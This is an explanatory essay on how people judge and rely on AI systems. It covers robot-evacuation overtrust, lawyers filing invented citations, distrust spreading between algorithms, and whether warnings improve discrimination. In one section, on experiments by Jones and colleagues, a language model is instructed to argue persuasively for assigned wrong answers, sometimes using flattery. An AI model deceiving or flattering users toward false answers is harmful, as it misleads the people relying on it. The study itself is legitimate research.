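In a hypothetical example, an AI system answers 80% of easy questions and 95% of hard ones correctly. Its user can answer 90% of the easy questions alone and can take the hard ones to a colleague who is right 85% of the time. The user tests the system only on easy questions, because they can't check its answers to hard ones, and finds that it gets 20% wrong. Assuming that accuracy falls with difficulty, the user concludes that the system is right on at most 80% of hard questions. They keep asking the colleague, and so get 10 more of every 100 hard questions wrong than they would have by using the system.

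A second system is right on 99% of easy questions but only 70% of hard ones. The same user sees it make almost no mistakes. People who are nearly perfect on easy questions usually do well on hard ones, so the user guesses that this system is right on about 90% of hard questions, stops consulting the colleague and uses the system for everything.

The table shows the expected number of right answers on 100 easy and 100 hard questions. When the user doesn't use the system, they answer easy questions themselves and ask the colleague hard ones.

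| How the user uses the system | First system (80% easy, 95% hard) | Second system (99% easy, 70% hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 175 | 175 |
| For everything | 175 | 169 |
| Only for easy questions | 165 | 184 |
| Only for hard questions | 185 | 160 |

The user never uses the first system, so they get 175 right instead of 185. With the second, they get 169 instead of 184. They also rank the two systems in the wrong order for hard questions, where they can't recognise the errors.

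People can also get more wrong answers from a more capable model if its success on hard questions leads them to misjudge where it works. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that always get arithmetic right. One can do only arithmetic, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users who see the second model handle advanced problems may trust it with all three. If they ask equally many questions of each kind, a third of its answers will be wrong. Users of the first model, who give it only arithmetic, will get no wrong answers.

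The researchers found some sign of this in real models. They compared eight, of which GPT-4 was then the most capable. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight if users would accept any answer they thought more likely right than wrong, but worst if users insisted on 99% confidence. However, the models' scores were very close at the 99% level, and all eight models are now old.

### All or nothing

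Someone who thinks of an AI as simply more or less able than a person will tend to use it for everything or nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of mathematics questions. People answered 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set correctly, while the AI answered 66% of each correctly. Participants passed 60 questions, one at a time, to either a person or the AI and saw whether each answer was right. They then chose whether a person or the AI would answer ten more questions from each set.

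The best choice was to give the easy questions to people and the hard ones to the AI, for an expected 14.4 right answers out of 20. Using the AI for everything would give 13.2, and using people for everything 10.1.

Some participants met the AI as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others met it as a "black box" described in impersonal terms. In the first group, 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 15% in the second. The best choice was also more common in the second group, at 73% compared with 55%.

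The researchers suggest that a humanlike presentation encourages people to expect humanlike strengths and weaknesses. The figures come from a second sample of 117 people, who had learned which questions were at grade-school level and which were at high-school level. In an earlier sample of 309, fewer people gave everything to the black box, but they made the best choice no more often. Many people in that earlier sample seem to have misjudged how hard the questions were for people.

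### When easy failures made little difference

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected people to be less willing to use an AI tool after it failed at easy tasks than after it failed at hard ones, but their study, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, did not find this. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex ones.

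Participants then bid for a chance to use the tool themselves, which paid 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Under the rules, the best strategy was to bid exactly what that opportunity was worth to them, so someone who expected to succeed half the time should have bid 25 cents. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids were almost the same whether the failures were on easy diagrams (23 cents on average) or hard ones (25 cents), and the difference could be due to chance.

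This contradicts Dreyfuss and Raux less than it seems to. Their extra drop of five percentage points after an easy failure would be worth only 2.5 cents in these bids, and Anthis and colleagues had planned their study to detect a difference of about five cents. Anthis and colleagues did find that people's opinion of how useful AI is to them fell slightly more after easy failures. They also cite a 2022 study by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which people thought a predictive model was less accurate if it made its errors on tasks described as easy.

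The design may also have made failures on easy tasks less alarming. Because every failure was at one end of the scale, participants could learn where the tool was weak. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a machine's strange weaknesses if they are clear, as they accept that a calculator can't write a sentence. Participants could also see every failure, whether the diagram was simple or complex. The study varied task difficulty, while Müller-Trede and colleagues varied how easy the mistake was to recognise, which may matter more for reliance.

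A chatbot's weak spots are seldom so clear. Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a system can be very accurate on average and still be hard to use well, because users can't see which questions it handles reliably. It may answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks similar to the user. Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot for difficult tax questions would learn more by testing it on a few that an accountant has already answered than by asking it for the capital of Australia.

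## Adults who go on relying on a system that has been wrong

The people who bet against a forecasting model and the parents who turned away from Dewey gave up on systems that could have helped them. Adults also make the opposite mistake and follow a system they have just seen fail. The best-known example is a robot experiment at Georgia Tech.

### Following a robot out of a fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a wheeled robot led each of 26 volunteers to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes it entering the wrong room and driving in a circle twice. While the volunteers sat in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed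 them to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, but they could also leave by the marked door they had come in through.

All 26 followed the robot. The researchers then tested worse failures with 16 other people. For some, the robot stopped on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter said it had broken down. For others, it pointed to a dark room during the emergency. Going by the totals Robinette gave in a WUSF interview, *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016), 11 of these 16 followed the robot, two stayed beside it and three went to the front door.

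All 13 people in the main experiment who had seen the robot navigate badly still followed it. That is a small sample, but it is enough to show that the robot's mistakes put off very few people. If each person had had a one-in-four chance of refusing to follow, all 13 would have followed only about 2% of the time.

The participants' reasons for following the robot are less clear. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have felt no real danger, wanted to be polite or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. They could also reasonably have assumed that a university wouldn't let a robot lead them into harm. The way back to the front door led through the smoky hallway, so a different exit may have looked safer.

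The same researchers had found nearly the opposite in a computer simulation. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016), people followed a robot to a meeting room and then had 30 seconds to escape a fire. In the emergency, 71% of those the robot had led efficiently followed it again, compared with 24% of those it had led by a roundabout route. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people who feel in danger may hand responsibility to the robot. But the two experiments also differed in whether the robot and the experimenters were physically present, so danger may not explain the difference in results.

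Later experiments haven't settled the matter. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), a smoke alarm surprised 112 people, and about 95% followed a robot to a distant exit. In one condition described in the same team's *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), the robot led 14 people to a room without trouble, and 12 followed it after the alarm. This confirms that people follow robots in an alarm, but it can't show whether an earlier mistake would have stopped them.

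In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues describe a virtual-reality test they designed to address the objection that participants feel obliged to follow the robot. Participants explore a building freely and choose their own way out. In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a simulated shooting begins, then leads people away from nearby exits and towards the shooter. For a comparison group, the robot switches off when the shooting starts. The paper doesn't report how many people followed the robot.

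In a related experiment at the same university, about two-thirds of participants changed a simulated life-or-death decision when a robot disagreed with them, according to UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024). The researchers had told them that the robot could be wrong, and its advice was random.

### Five conversations with a language model

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to a language model's record. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with a model and answered those again. In each conversation, the model argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The assigned answer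 was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, the model always argued against the participant's original answer.

Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The table shows how often participants adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation. The "unsure" columns come from two experiments with 251 students, who had been unsure about the fifth question. The "confident" columns come from a third experiment, in which participants had originally been right and about 95% confident, so adopting the model's answer was always a mistake.

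| Model's first four answers | Unsure, told the results | Unsure, not told | Confident, told the results | Confident, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

Participants who learned of the model's errors relied on it much less. But when they were unsure, 61% still adopted the answer of a model that had been wrong four times out of four, compared with about 40% expected by chance given how unsure they were. The formula for learning from a record gives such a model a one-in-six chance of being right the next time, so they should have kept their own answer.

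When nobody pointed out the errors, the model's record made no reliable difference, since the gap between 48% and 38% could easily be chance. Participants couldn't take into account errors they hadn't recognised, so their continued reliance wasn't stubbornness. They did resist some false claims as they heard them. When participants disagreed with the model in the first four conversations of the experiment without feedback, it won them over 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. But this resistance didn't carry over to the fifth conversation.

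Learning that the model had been right could also mislead people. After four confirmed right answers, 67% of the confident participants gave up a correct answer for the model's false one, compared with 38% when nobody had confirmed the model's answers. They had some reason to trust the model, since it had just corrected them on two questions where they had been confidently wrong. Feedback taught them how far to trust the model in general but didn't help them see that its latest answer was false.

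In the fourth experiment, which used a newer model and gave feedback, 83% of participants adopted the model's answer the first time it differed from their own, without waiting for evidence that the model was accurate. The figure was 90% after four right answers, which isn't reliably higher, and 55% when half its earlier answers had been right. The adults seem to have assumed from the start that the model was accurate, much as three-year-olds do with speakers, so wrong answers could lower their trust much more than right answers could raise it.

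That experiment also used human advisers. Participants adopted a human adviser's answer 51% of the time after four right answers and 45% after a half-right record, so a good record raised adoption far less for human advisers than for the model. But human advisers often had to defend answers they didn't believe, and some gave bad reasons for right answers, which may have made a good record look like luck.

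These figures probably overstate how often people accept wrong answers from an ordinary chatbot. The researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to give false information, and participants weren't supposed to look anything up.

### What people say and what they do

People's opinion of a system can fall without much change in how they use it. Students who had learned of all the model's errors rated their willingness to follow its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just followed it on the fifth question. Those who got no feedback thought the model that was always wrong had made more mistakes than the one that was always right, but they followed both equally often. A researcher who only asked for ratings would have concluded that both groups had become more careful.

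In other studies, people rely more on systems they trust more. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner offered people a robot guide through two virtual mazes. Reported trust fell by 53% when the robot performed poorly, and people who said they trusted it were much more likely to use it (a correlation of about 0.75). However, the researchers asked about trust after people had decided whether to use the robot, so some may have given an answer to fit their choice.

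*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports even higher correlations, from 0.80 to 0.95, between trust after one interaction and accepting the AI's advice in the next. They are calculated from averages across all users at each level of trust, which smooths out differences between individuals. Users in the study wrongly followed the AI most often when they rated their trust at 9 or 10, and wrongly rejected it most often when their trust was below 5.

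Ratings also miss small changes in belief. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who used an AI system for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated its future accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The estimate didn't change in 67% of cases. When it did change, it moved on average about as far as Bayes' rule implied.

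People may learn from a system's answer without changing the estimate they report of its accuracy. Suppose a user starts with an estimate of 85% and gives it as much weight as ten observed answers. A right answer should raise the estimate to 86%, a change many people wouldn't bother to report, while an error should lower it to 77%. Consistent with this, Biswas and colleagues found that people were more likely to change their estimate when the result was further from what they had expected.

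### Lawyers and invented citations

In June 2023, a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 fine in *Mata v. Avianca* over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The story spread widely, and the programmer Simon Willison hoped it would make other lawyers more careful. He later looked back on that hope as naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025).

The *Mata* fine appears in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database in which the legal scholar Damien Charlotin collects court decisions about such filings. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts the database's entries that involve an American lawyer: 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. Law360 Canada found seven Canadian decisions that flagged invented citations in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026.

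Larger penalties haven't stopped lawyers from citing fake cases generated by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay their opponents $59,500. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that a judge ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford points out that the filings continue despite court orders about AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

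Hundreds of lawyers have filed invented citations despite years of publicity, fines and training, but these numbers don't show that individual lawyers fail to learn from their own mistakes. A lawyer who cites a fake case in 2026 may never have caught a chatbot in an error before. To study individual learning, researchers would have to follow the same lawyers before and after a sanction.

We can't tell from the counts whether lawyers as a group have become less careful. If five times as many filings used AI in 2025 as in 2024, and courts were three times as likely to catch an invented case, the number of decisions would rise fifteenfold even if lawyers were as careful as before. The American count rose by about that much. The database also misses every fake citation that no court wrote about, so the true number of fake citations is higher.

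### Older adults

The students in the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues were about 21 on average, and participants in the fourth were about 37. Evidence on older people comes from a game in which an investor repeatedly gives money to partners who return a lot or a little. The game tests how people learn from a partner's record, although that record shows fairness instead of accuracy.

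*Age and loneliness relate to reduced trust learning* (Sladky, Riva and Lamm, 2026) compared 52 adults aged 64 to 84 with 62 aged 20 to 33. Each played 20 rounds with a trustworthy partner and 20 with an untrustworthy one, investing between one and ten points a round. Older adults invested less in the first round (5.2 points, compared with 6.4), before they knew anything about either partner. Their investments and trustworthiness ratings also differed less between the two partners. This was mainly because they invested less in the trustworthy partner, while the two age groups treated the untrustworthy one about the same.

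In a smaller study, *Social Associative Learning and Trust Formation Across Adulthood* (Seaman, Christensen and colleagues, 2020), 37 older and 36 younger adults played 15 rounds with each of three partners. Both groups shared similar amounts overall, but older adults gave less to trustworthy partners and more to untrustworthy ones than younger adults did. As a group, older adults also learned less.

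Both studies found that older adults made less use of a partner's record than younger adults did, but only the smaller one found that they gave more to a bad partner. If the same holds for AI, older users should be slower to make use of a good chatbot and may be slower to stop using a bad one. This is a guess, because the bad partners were selfish and kept the money, whereas a chatbot that gives a wrong date is only mistaken. The studies also compared people of different generations, so age itself may not be the cause.

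### Why people keep following

The simplest explanation, that people don't notice the errors, has the best evidence. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to receive feedback with the correct answers, which reduced the share of confident participants who followed the always-wrong model from 48% to 21%. Even a robot's failure can be hard to recognise. While planning the maze experiment, Robinette and colleagues tested a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes.

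Spot checks can miss errors too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in specialised legal research tools. A lawyer who tests such a tool on three questions would see no errors 57% of the time at the lower rate and 30% at the higher.

People do better when a system's mistakes are visible in its answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT gave one participant 2008 as the year Tesla's first car came out and later changed it to 2006. The participant noticed, checked the individual facts in three more exchanges and reached the right answer. Another participant rejected ChatGPT's answer after seeing it contradict itself. These are single cases, but they suggest that people can use inconsistencies as a warning when they notice them.

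People followed a robot they had just watched drive in circles, and a model they knew had been wrong four times, so unnoticed errors can't explain these cases. Some of them may have felt they had nothing better to go on. Participants who knew that the model had always been wrong followed it 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answer and 21% when they were confident. Those figures come from separate experiments, but within each of the four experiments, people with more confidence in their first answer were harder to persuade. This fits the prediction, based on studies of children, that errors matter less when rejecting an answer leaves a person without another one.

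People are also less likely to follow an evacuation robot when they can follow other people instead. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which groups of people ran towards a different exit from the one the robot indicated, and most participants went with the crowd.

There is less direct evidence that people skip checks because of the effort. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder for the model to persuade, but they may also have known more. The court cases are suggestive, since a lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes and has a lot to lose. But checking 20 citations at three minutes each takes an hour, and a lawyer who has never seen the tool invent a case may think that a waste of time.

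A fluent explanation also makes people more likely to accept an answer. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants adopted the model's answer 17% of the time when they got only a one-line hint naming it, and 42% of the time when they had a conversation. Conversations with early flattery succeeded more often, although the researchers didn't assign flattery at random. In the on-screen evacuation, many people followed a robot that had earlier taken a roundabout route if it displayed the message "This exit is closer". That exit was about as far away as the marked one.

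However, fluency doesn't seem to stop people from learning from errors. Among participants who got feedback, reliance in conversations was 67% after four right answers and 21% after four wrong ones. With hints, it was 25% and 6%, a roughly similar proportional difference. People therefore rely more on a persuasive system at first, and still rely on it more after the same errors.

Hearing the model's arguments helped people tell true claims from false ones only if they were already fairly sure of their own answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 90% confident were about 17 percentage points more likely to give in to a true claim than to a false one. For people who were 50% confident, the difference was about one point.

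## One system's mistakes and distrust of AI in general

A user who catches a chatbot naming Sydney as Australia's capital has reason to trust that chatbot less. They may also doubt the translation app on their phone, or the program that calculates their neighbour's disability benefits. Whether this wider doubt makes sense depends on how much the other systems have in common with the one that failed.

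### From one algorithm to another

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) studied how people react to news of government failures. In one experiment, 205 people read about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-funded care had dropped from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and the others that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.3 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person. The gap was again about half a point in a representative sample of 300 Americans and among 202 people with a background in technology.

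Everyone in these experiments read about a failure, so people may have expected algorithms to be bad at this work anyway. A later experiment makes that less likely. When the researchers added that states use different contractors and that their algorithms have little in common, the rating for the other algorithm fell from 5.3 to 4.6, about the same as for a person. Someone who thought all algorithms were unfit for the job would have had little reason to change their rating. Longoni and colleagues conclude that people see algorithms as more like one another than humans are, and so treat one algorithm's failure as evidence about the rest.

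In another experiment, 502 people took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and their scores made no difference to how much they generalised. Human oversight did seem to help. People rated failure less likely when the second algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision (4.3, compared with 5.4). But they may have expected that person to catch the algorithm's errors, rather than expecting the algorithm to make fewer.

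People who read about a failed algorithm also said they would be slightly less likely to apply for disability benefits if their own state used an algorithm. If they acted on that, another state's mistake could lead them to lose money they were entitled to.

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, found a similar pattern in moral judgements. About 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed harmful software at work as an excuse for falling behind. Readers of that version thought worse of that kind of assistant in general, and the effect was about as large for chatbots as for people. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and readers judged all AIs or all humans. Misconduct lowered their opinion of the whole group only when the assistant was an AI. This may be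 partly because everyone has known many people, so one more bad one should change little.

One chatbot's mistake can reasonably lower a user's trust in others. Suppose a user thinks that all of today's chatbots have the same accuracy on tax questions, and that it is equally likely to be 95% or 75%. The user should expect any chatbot to be right 85% of the time. An error is five times as likely if the accuracy is 75%, so seeing one raises the probability of 75% accuracy from 1/2 to 5/6. The user should now expect every chatbot, including those they have never tried, to be right about 78% of the time. If the user instead thinks that each chatbot's accuracy is unrelated to the others', the error should lower their trust only in the chatbot that made it.

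The second assumption fits the benefit algorithms better, because different contractors and agencies build them. Chatbots are more alike, and some apps run on the same underlying model. In the car wash test, 42 of 53 models gave the wrong answer on the first try, so on that question, at least, one model's failure was good evidence about the others.

### A faulty gauge and its neighbours

Distrust can also spread between parts of a single machine. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) describes a driver whose adaptive cruise control performs badly. The driver's trust is "component-specific" if they lose trust only in the cruise control, and "system-wide" if they also lose trust in the car's other automated systems.

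In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) tested this with 36 people who monitored two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had an automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both into a single estimate of reliability. According to *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, this strategy should cause one unreliable aid to lower trust in those near it.

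The good aid also raises trust in the bad one. If one aid is always right and the other is right 70% of the time, a person who averages their accuracy will expect each to be right 85% of the time, and so will trust the first too little and the second too much.

In the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the AI system had a different accuracy for each task. For every ten points higher that someone estimated its accuracy at the end of one task, they estimated it three to four points higher at the start of the next. That much carry-over could be sensible when the same system does each task. But within each task, people's estimates moved only about half as fast as Bayes' rule implies, so a misleading impression from the previous task would take longer to correct.

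*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) had people use several algorithms for different tasks. According to the summary by Biswas and colleagues, one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Children may do something similar, since they became more careful about the next claim after hearing false facts from several search results, each in a different voice.

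### Labels that name AI as the author

Labels can lower trust in AI-written text before the reader has seen any mistake in it. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed 16 news headlines to almost 2,000 Americans. Half of the headlines were true, and ChatGPT had written half of each kind. An "AI-generated" label reduced belief in a headline and willingness to share it by about 2.7 percentage points, whether or not the headline was true. A "false" label reduced them by 9.3 points.

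The AI label couldn't have helped people recognise false headlines in this experiment, because ChatGPT's headlines were false no more often than the journalists'. The label also lowered ratings of journalists' headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled. Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals.

A second experiment, with about 3,000 Americans and Britons, suggests that people wrongly assumed the label meant AI had written the whole article. When the researchers explained that AI had only polished a journalist's text, or written a first draft from a journalist's sources, the label had no reliable effect. The distrust did not spread in either experiment. People rated unlabelled headlines much as before and trusted the news as much.

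Pennycook (2022) and co-authors earlier found the same drop in belief in true and false headlines among 4,034 Americans. But labels don't always reduce a text's influence. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which messages about public policy shifted the views of more than 1,500 Americans by almost ten percentage points on average. It made no difference whether the label named AI or a human expert, although most participants believed the labels. Perhaps people judge an argument by the reasons it gives but have little except the source to go on when they judge a headline.

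Worry about AI is also different from distrust of its answers. Altay and Gilardi's participants were generally worried that people would use AI to create false news, yet the label changed their ratings by less than three points. Answers to a poll question about whether AI is good for society may reflect fears about jobs or privacy, and someone with those fears can still rightly accept a chatbot's recipe conversion. The two attitudes may be related, though. In one experiment by Longoni and colleagues, people who were more uncomfortable with new technology generalised more from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm.

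### Warnings about false information

General warnings can make people doubt true claims as well as false ones. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, tips on judging the news and news coverage of misinformation. The 6,127 participants, in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, each saw two posts of one kind and then rated true and false claims on a four-point scale.

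In the United States, only fact-checks helped people tell true claims from false ones. They lowered ratings of false claims by about 0.36 points, though those that emphasised who had made the false claim also lowered ratings of true claims, by about 0.11. Tips on spotting fake news lowered ratings of false claims by only 0.14 points, and tips on spotting bias made people doubt true claims without reliably reducing belief in false ones.

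Nothing improved that ability in Poland, and one kind of news coverage made it worse. The results in Hong Kong were too weak to be reliable. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, both the benefits and the harms had disappeared.

Advice about a particular subject can have the same problem. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that tips on judging health news made people more suspicious of accurate news about cancer, and suggests also teaching people what to trust.

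### Separating caution from judgement

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, and 90 of them are true. Before a warning, its user accepts 90% of the true answers and 60% of the false ones. After the warning, the user accepts 75% of the true ones and 35% of the false ones. Has the user become better at judging answers, or only more cautious?

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War, offers a way to tell. Imagine that each answer seems plausible to the user to some degree. True answers seem more plausible on average, but both kinds vary, and each forms a bell curve of the same width. The user accepts every answer above some cut-off. A more cautious user has a higher cut-off, while a better judge has curves that are further apart. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

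d′ = z(share of true answers accepted) − z(share of false answers accepted)

Here z converts the share of answers a user accepts into the distance, in standard deviations, of a curve's centre above the cut-off. If the user accepts 90% of true answers, the centre of the true-answer curve is 1.28 above the cut-off. If they accept 60% of false answers, the centre of the false-answer curve is 0.25 above it, so the two centres are 1.03 apart. After the warning, the centres are 0.67 above the cut-off and 0.39 below it, or 1.06 apart.

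| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted, out of 90 | 81 | 67.5 |
| False answers accepted, out of 10 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 85 | 74 |
| d′ | 1.03 | 1.06 |

The user is almost no better at telling true answers from false ones. In every hundred decisions, they reject 13.5 more true answers and only 2.5 more false ones, so they make 11 more wrong decisions.

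The warning would look successful by a simpler measure, the share of true answers accepted minus the share of false answers accepted. That difference grows from 30 percentage points to 40, although d′ hardly changes. Higham and co-authors warn that comparing average ratings of true and false items can mislead researchers in a similar way.

### The dispute over inoculation games

This problem is central to a dispute about *Bad News*, an online game that more than a million people have played. Players pretend to spread misinformation and win followers with tricks such as conspiracy theories and emotional language. The designers hope a small dose of these tricks will work like a vaccine and help players resist real misinformation.

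*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. When the true and false items were comparable, players became more likely to call any item false, but no better at telling true items from false ones.

The choice of headlines can hide a general rise in suspicion. In the first study of *Bad News*, the true headlines were so well known that people already rated them near the top of the scale, while the researchers had invented the false ones. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* explains that such a rise in suspicion can look like an improvement or like no effect, depending on how believable the headlines were to begin with.

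Researchers who support inoculation disagree. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* reports that players became better at recognising manipulative posts in two large experiments. Their belief in real news fell in the first experiment, but in the second it fell for one set of headlines and rose for another. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos both helped people tell real news from misinformation without making them more suspicious overall.

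That is far more data than the critics had reanalysed, but all of it came from the research group's own studies, as the psychologist Tom Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation*. If those studies share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them won't remove it.

*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) revisits an Indian study that had found one of the clearest improvements. All participants in that study saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants but swapped the two sets for about half of them. The game had no reliable effect on discrimination or on general suspicion, although the experiment was large enough to detect an improvement as big as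 the original one.

The evidence for *Bad News* is therefore weaker than you would expect from a total of 37,025 participants. Inoculation may still work in other forms, such as videos, but researchers outside the group need to test them.

### When a warning is worth its cost

In the chatbot example, the warning makes the user reject 5.4 true answers for every false one it helps them avoid. The warning does more good than harm if accepting a false answer is more than 5.4 times as harmful as rejecting a true one. It would therefore do more harm than good for recipe conversions, where most errors spoil a meal at worst. It would help someone asking whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat, because wrongly accepting a "yes" could kill them, while wrongly rejecting it would only mean going without the mushroom.

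The trade-off also depends on how often the chatbot is right. The table is based on the assumption that the warning changes the user's acceptance rates by the same amounts in each case.

| True answers out of 100 | More true answers rejected | False answers avoided | How many times worse a false answer must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 0.6 |
| 90 | 13.5 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| 99 | 14.9 | 0.25 | 59 |

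The same warning can therefore help users of a poor system and harm users of a good one. Similarly, Hoes and colleagues argue that because most people see far less misinformation than reliable news, even a small rise in general suspicion of news may do more harm than good.

A warning does less harm if people check doubtful answers instead of rejecting them. The warned user doubts 29 answers out of 100, up from 13. If a reliable check takes two minutes, the 16 extra checks take 32 minutes. With those checks, the user accepts 2.5 fewer false answers without losing any true ones, so avoiding each false answer takes about 13 minutes.

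### What improves discrimination

Experience with AI seems to make people more cautious and perhaps slightly better at judging its advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with experience switched to the AI's suggestion 32.3% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 40.2% for people without. They also switched less often when the AI was right and they were wrong, at 47.1% compared with 51.0%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.39 for people with experience and 0.27 for people without, a small difference. The study didn't control who had experience, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

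Feedback on individual judgements can help, though the gain may be small. Seabrooke and colleagues summarise an experiment by Leder and colleagues in which 2,558 people played the game *Bad News*. Those who only played became more suspicious but no better at telling true news from false. Those who also did exercises with feedback became very slightly better at it, and their general suspicion rose less than half as much.

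Feedback is likely to work best when it shows what the wrong answers have in common. A user who learns only that a chatbot is wrong one time in ten still doesn't know which answers to doubt. The feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had this problem.

Knowing where a system fails can make a much larger difference. Suppose 20 of the chatbot's 100 answers are about tax, and eight of its ten errors are among them. A user who knows that tax is its weak subject could reject all 20 tax answers and accept the other 80, which include 78 of the 90 true answers and only two of the ten false ones. Their d′ would be about 1.95, compared with 1.06 after the general warning, even if they couldn't tell whether any particular answer was true by judging its content.

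Warnings on individual answers can have a similar effect if they are well placed. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, d′ was about zero when people saw the AI system's ordinary messages and about 1 when they saw precise descriptions and well-placed doubts. However, the researchers had to place the doubts themselves.

These results suggest that a lesson on AI should spend less time telling students that chatbots make mistakes and more time showing them which questions a particular chatbot gets wrong. Students would need new lessons as the models changed.

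The user who knows about the chatbot's weakness also doesn't have to throw away the 12 correct tax answers. If each answer takes three minutes to check, they can check all 20 tax answers in an hour and find eight of the ten errors. Checking the other 80 answers would take four more hours and find only two more errors.
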